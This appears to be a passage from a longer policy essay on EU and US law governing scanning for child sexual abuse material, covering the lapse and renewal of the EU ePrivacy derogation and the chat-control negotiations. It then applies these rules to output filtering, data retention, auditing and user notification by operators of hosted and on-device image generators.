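European law requires companies to have a legal basis even for voluntary scanning. Webmail and messaging apps came only under general data protection law until December 2020, when a new telecommunications code brought them under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages. From August 2021, a temporary regulation lifted that protection for companies searching for child abuse, but they still needed a legal ground under data protection law. The EU extended the regulation once, to 3 April 2026.

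The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not agree on another extension. Parliament wanted narrower detection and approval by a judge, according to its press release, reprinted by the Cyprus News Agency (CNA). On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the rule lapsed a week later, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had grave concerns about the effect on investigations.

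The lapse was a poor test of those concerns because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning without the exception, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They had relied on it for nearly five years.

The Council sent the proposal back to Parliament. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection needed 360 votes at that stage. Parliament amended the proposal to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and a motion to reject the amended text failed by 276 votes to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that every government except Hungary's then approved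 the text.

The new *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on this temporary exception applies until 3 April 2028. It excludes audio and any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for client-side scanning, because they cover a message on the sender's phone that has not yet been encrypted. France accepted the law so that companies could resume their reports, but objected in a statement to the Council of the European Union that this wording was very broad.

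### The permanent regulation

The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order a service, even an encrypted one, to search for abuse material. Parliament agreed to these orders in 2023, but only with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort. The Council removed the orders from its own version in November 2025 and asked the Commission to consider within three years whether to bring them back.

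*No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reports that by late June 2026 negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note prepared for the member states' ambassadors that month, describes a compromise that treats public and private material differently. Authorities could order searches of public content through a light procedure, and a new EU Centre could search it too. Companies could search private content on their own initiative if they notified the Centre, but national authorities could suspend those searches. Authorities could also order searches aimed at specific users.

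Parliament objected to voluntary searches of private content, even for known material. After talks on 29 September, the Council's presidency acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* by Alexandersson (2026), who writes for a Swedish digital rights group. Some governments opposed targeted orders, while others opposed any order that led to indiscriminate scanning.

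The governments also disagree about what companies may look for. At least nine want voluntary searches to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, with prior approval. The error rates reported earlier support caution, since Google's hash matches were right far more often than Yubo's flags for new material and grooming.

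Accounts of how the law treats encryption differ. anoni.net reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. According to the Council's June note, the law covers encrypted services but does not require anyone to decrypt messages or give access to them. A messaging company could therefore have to assess the risks on its service without being able to read what its users send.

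Even the explicit protection of encrypted messages may be removed from the rules on voluntary scanning in the final talks. The Irish presidency of the Council has proposed removing it, according to a leaked document described in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices. Ambassadors met on 2 December, and the talks are due to end on 8 December.

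Child protection groups want an agreement soon, and the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without one (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). But nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Parliament's negotiators have held out for so long that the Council has apparently considered going around them (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). If the talks fail, companies would not immediately lose their legal cover, because the temporary rule stays in force until 2028.

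### What a hosted generator already knows

These disputes concern messages that the company in the middle has no need to read. A company that hosts an image generator, however, has to process every request, and its own computers make the picture. If software checks that picture before delivery and then discards the score, nobody learns anything about the user that the company's systems did not already have. The European rules on messages probably do not cover this check, because they apply to communication between people, but general data protection law does.

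The user loses far more privacy when the company stores requests, lets employees read them or passes them to others. The generator in the earlier example makes 10 million images a day and withholds about 10,090 of them. If the operator kept every image for 30 days, it would hold 300 million, nearly all of them innocent, compared with about 303,000 if it kept only the withheld ones. Thieves, curious employees and courts could seek access to either collection, but the smaller one would expose about a thousandth as many images.

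A reviewer needs the withheld pictures and the requests behind them to distinguish an offender from a medical illustrator, so the operator cannot delete everything. A count of blocked requests would reveal less about the user, but it would not distinguish the two. A reasonable compromise is to keep the pictures only until somebody has reviewed the account, and the count for longer.

Conversations with a chatbot need more care than image requests. People tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and abuse they have suffered, and a flag on one message can lead a reviewer to read weeks of conversation. The operator can show the reviewer the flagged message and a few around it, require a reason for opening the rest, and record who opened what.

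A report discloses the most, because it gives a person's identity and words to NCMEC and often to a foreign police force. The company can withdraw a mistaken report, but the recipients will still know what it disclosed.

### Private and on-device models

Some AI systems are designed so that the company never sees the request. A model may run entirely on a phone, or on servers whose contents the company's own staff cannot read, such as those of Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024.

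An output filter can run on the company's servers or on the user's device. If a filter on the device only withholds a picture and tells the user why, it resembles Apple's Communication Safety feature, and no outsider learns anything. But the company loses the account history, human review and reports, which earlier sections showed to be the main defence against someone who keeps trying. If the filter instead reports matches to the company, it becomes client-side scanning, and all the objections to Apple's plan apply.

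The company could adopt a compromise between the two, modelled on Apple's vouchers, that lets it open flagged pictures only after an account has accumulated enough of them. This would work less well for a generator than for a photo library because a classifier's errors tend to cluster in a few innocent accounts. Those users could cross the threshold and lose the privacy the service had promised.

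The company could at least publish the filter's code so that experts could confirm what leaves the sealed system. They would have more trouble establishing what the filter detects, because nobody can read a classifier's targets from its parameters. A company could retrain the classifier to detect political images without changing the code.

### Why a required search differs from a voluntary one

An American law that ordered companies to look for CSAM might turn their scans into government searches under the Fourth Amendment, which could make it harder to convict the offenders they find.

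Government pressure short of an order can raise the same problem. Kamara and colleagues describe the EARN IT Act, a bill its sponsors presented as a way to set best practices for fighting CSAM. Critics feared that it would push companies away from end-to-end encryption. In Europe, critics of the Council's 2025 version similarly complained that it would reward or penalise companies according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". Under an American law built that way, a defendant could argue that the search was not really voluntary.

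The distinction also affects what happens after a voluntary search. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Jacobsen*, the government may repeat a private party's search without a warrant but may not go further. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied this to an email with four attached images, one of which AOL's filter had matched. NCMEC opened all four, and the court held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government and had searched more than AOL. In 2021 another appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google had matched by hash but that no employee had viewed in that case. Two other appeals courts have allowed officers to open such files, reasoning that a hash match makes the contents almost certain.

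That reasoning doesn't apply well to a newly generated image, because a classifier's score doesn't provide such certainty. An operator that wants police to be able to use its reports quickly therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to have a person look at the image before reporting it.

A law requiring generators to block abusive pictures would probably be legally safer than one requiring companies to search users' files, because the picture is the company's own product and blocking it collects no evidence. But the existing duty to report could still turn the required filter into a source of evidence for the police, and defendants would surely argue this. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring companies to make a safe product and letting them choose which checks to use.

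European critics have a different concern. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily, according to Reuter. He wants a judge to order each search on the basis of concrete suspicion. A company that operates in both places therefore faces opposite concerns, one about searches the state has required and the other about searches no court has ordered.

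### Limits on retention and use

The temporary European regulation sets the most detailed limits now in force, and the operator of a generative model could adopt many of them voluntarily. A company must delete data immediately if it finds nothing suspicious. If it finds something suspicious, it may keep the data for at most 12 months, and only to report the case, act against the account, make a hash of confirmed material, handle the user's complaint or answer the authorities.

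This limit nearly matches the year for which American law requires companies to preserve a report, but the European period starts when the company identifies the material and the American one when it sends the report. A company that takes two weeks to review a case and then keeps it for the American year would exceed the European limit by two weeks, though the regulation doesn't override other European and national duties to preserve data. A generator's operator could delete scores for delivered pictures immediately, keep withheld pictures for a few days and keep reported cases for the year.

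The company should also restrict what it searches for. Under the regulation, companies may scan only for child sexual abuse, and software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out the substance of a conversation. An AI company would find that condition hard to meet, because a language model that judges a whole conversation works by interpreting its content. It can more realistically limit how it uses the results. If it finds evidence of tax evasion while checking for abuse, it should not keep that evidence or pass it on.

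Outside auditors need access to the list and the record of changes. Concentrix audited every entry in NCMEC's list, so a full check is possible, but it happened once and NCMEC commissioned it. Auditors chosen by someone else could check a random sample each year, and the list-keeper could publish a fingerprint of each version, as Apple planned to do, so that nobody could substitute a different list between audits. For a classifier, auditors would also need to see which categories it was trained on and test it on lawful pictures that a government might want to suppress.

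Companies that rely on the regulation must publish the number and share of false positives for each technology every year. The first figures are due by 1 February 2027, according to Alexandersson. The Commission can prescribe a standard form, and it should use that form to set a common denominator for error rates, since the earlier figures from Google, Meta and Yubo were not comparable. The regulation does not require companies to estimate how much abuse material they miss. A generator's operator should publish both its false positives and an estimate of what it misses, with separate figures for blocked pictures, closed accounts and reports.

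The regulation also requires companies to tell users that they scan. If a company removes someone's content or blocks their account, it must tell them how to complain to the company, a data protection authority and a court. A person must confirm new material and suspected grooming before the company reports them. If the operator of an image generator followed this rule, a person would have to review every generated picture before the operator reported it as CSAM, because every generated picture is new.

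Telling users immediately that they have been reported can conflict with an investigation, since a suspect may destroy evidence. Negotiators on the permanent regulation have provisionally agreed that companies should not tell users about a report for six months. A company that runs an image generator can explain a blocked picture at once, because the user already knows that it did not arrive. If the company makes a report to the police, it can set a later date for telling the user and do so then, unless the authorities have obtained an extension.
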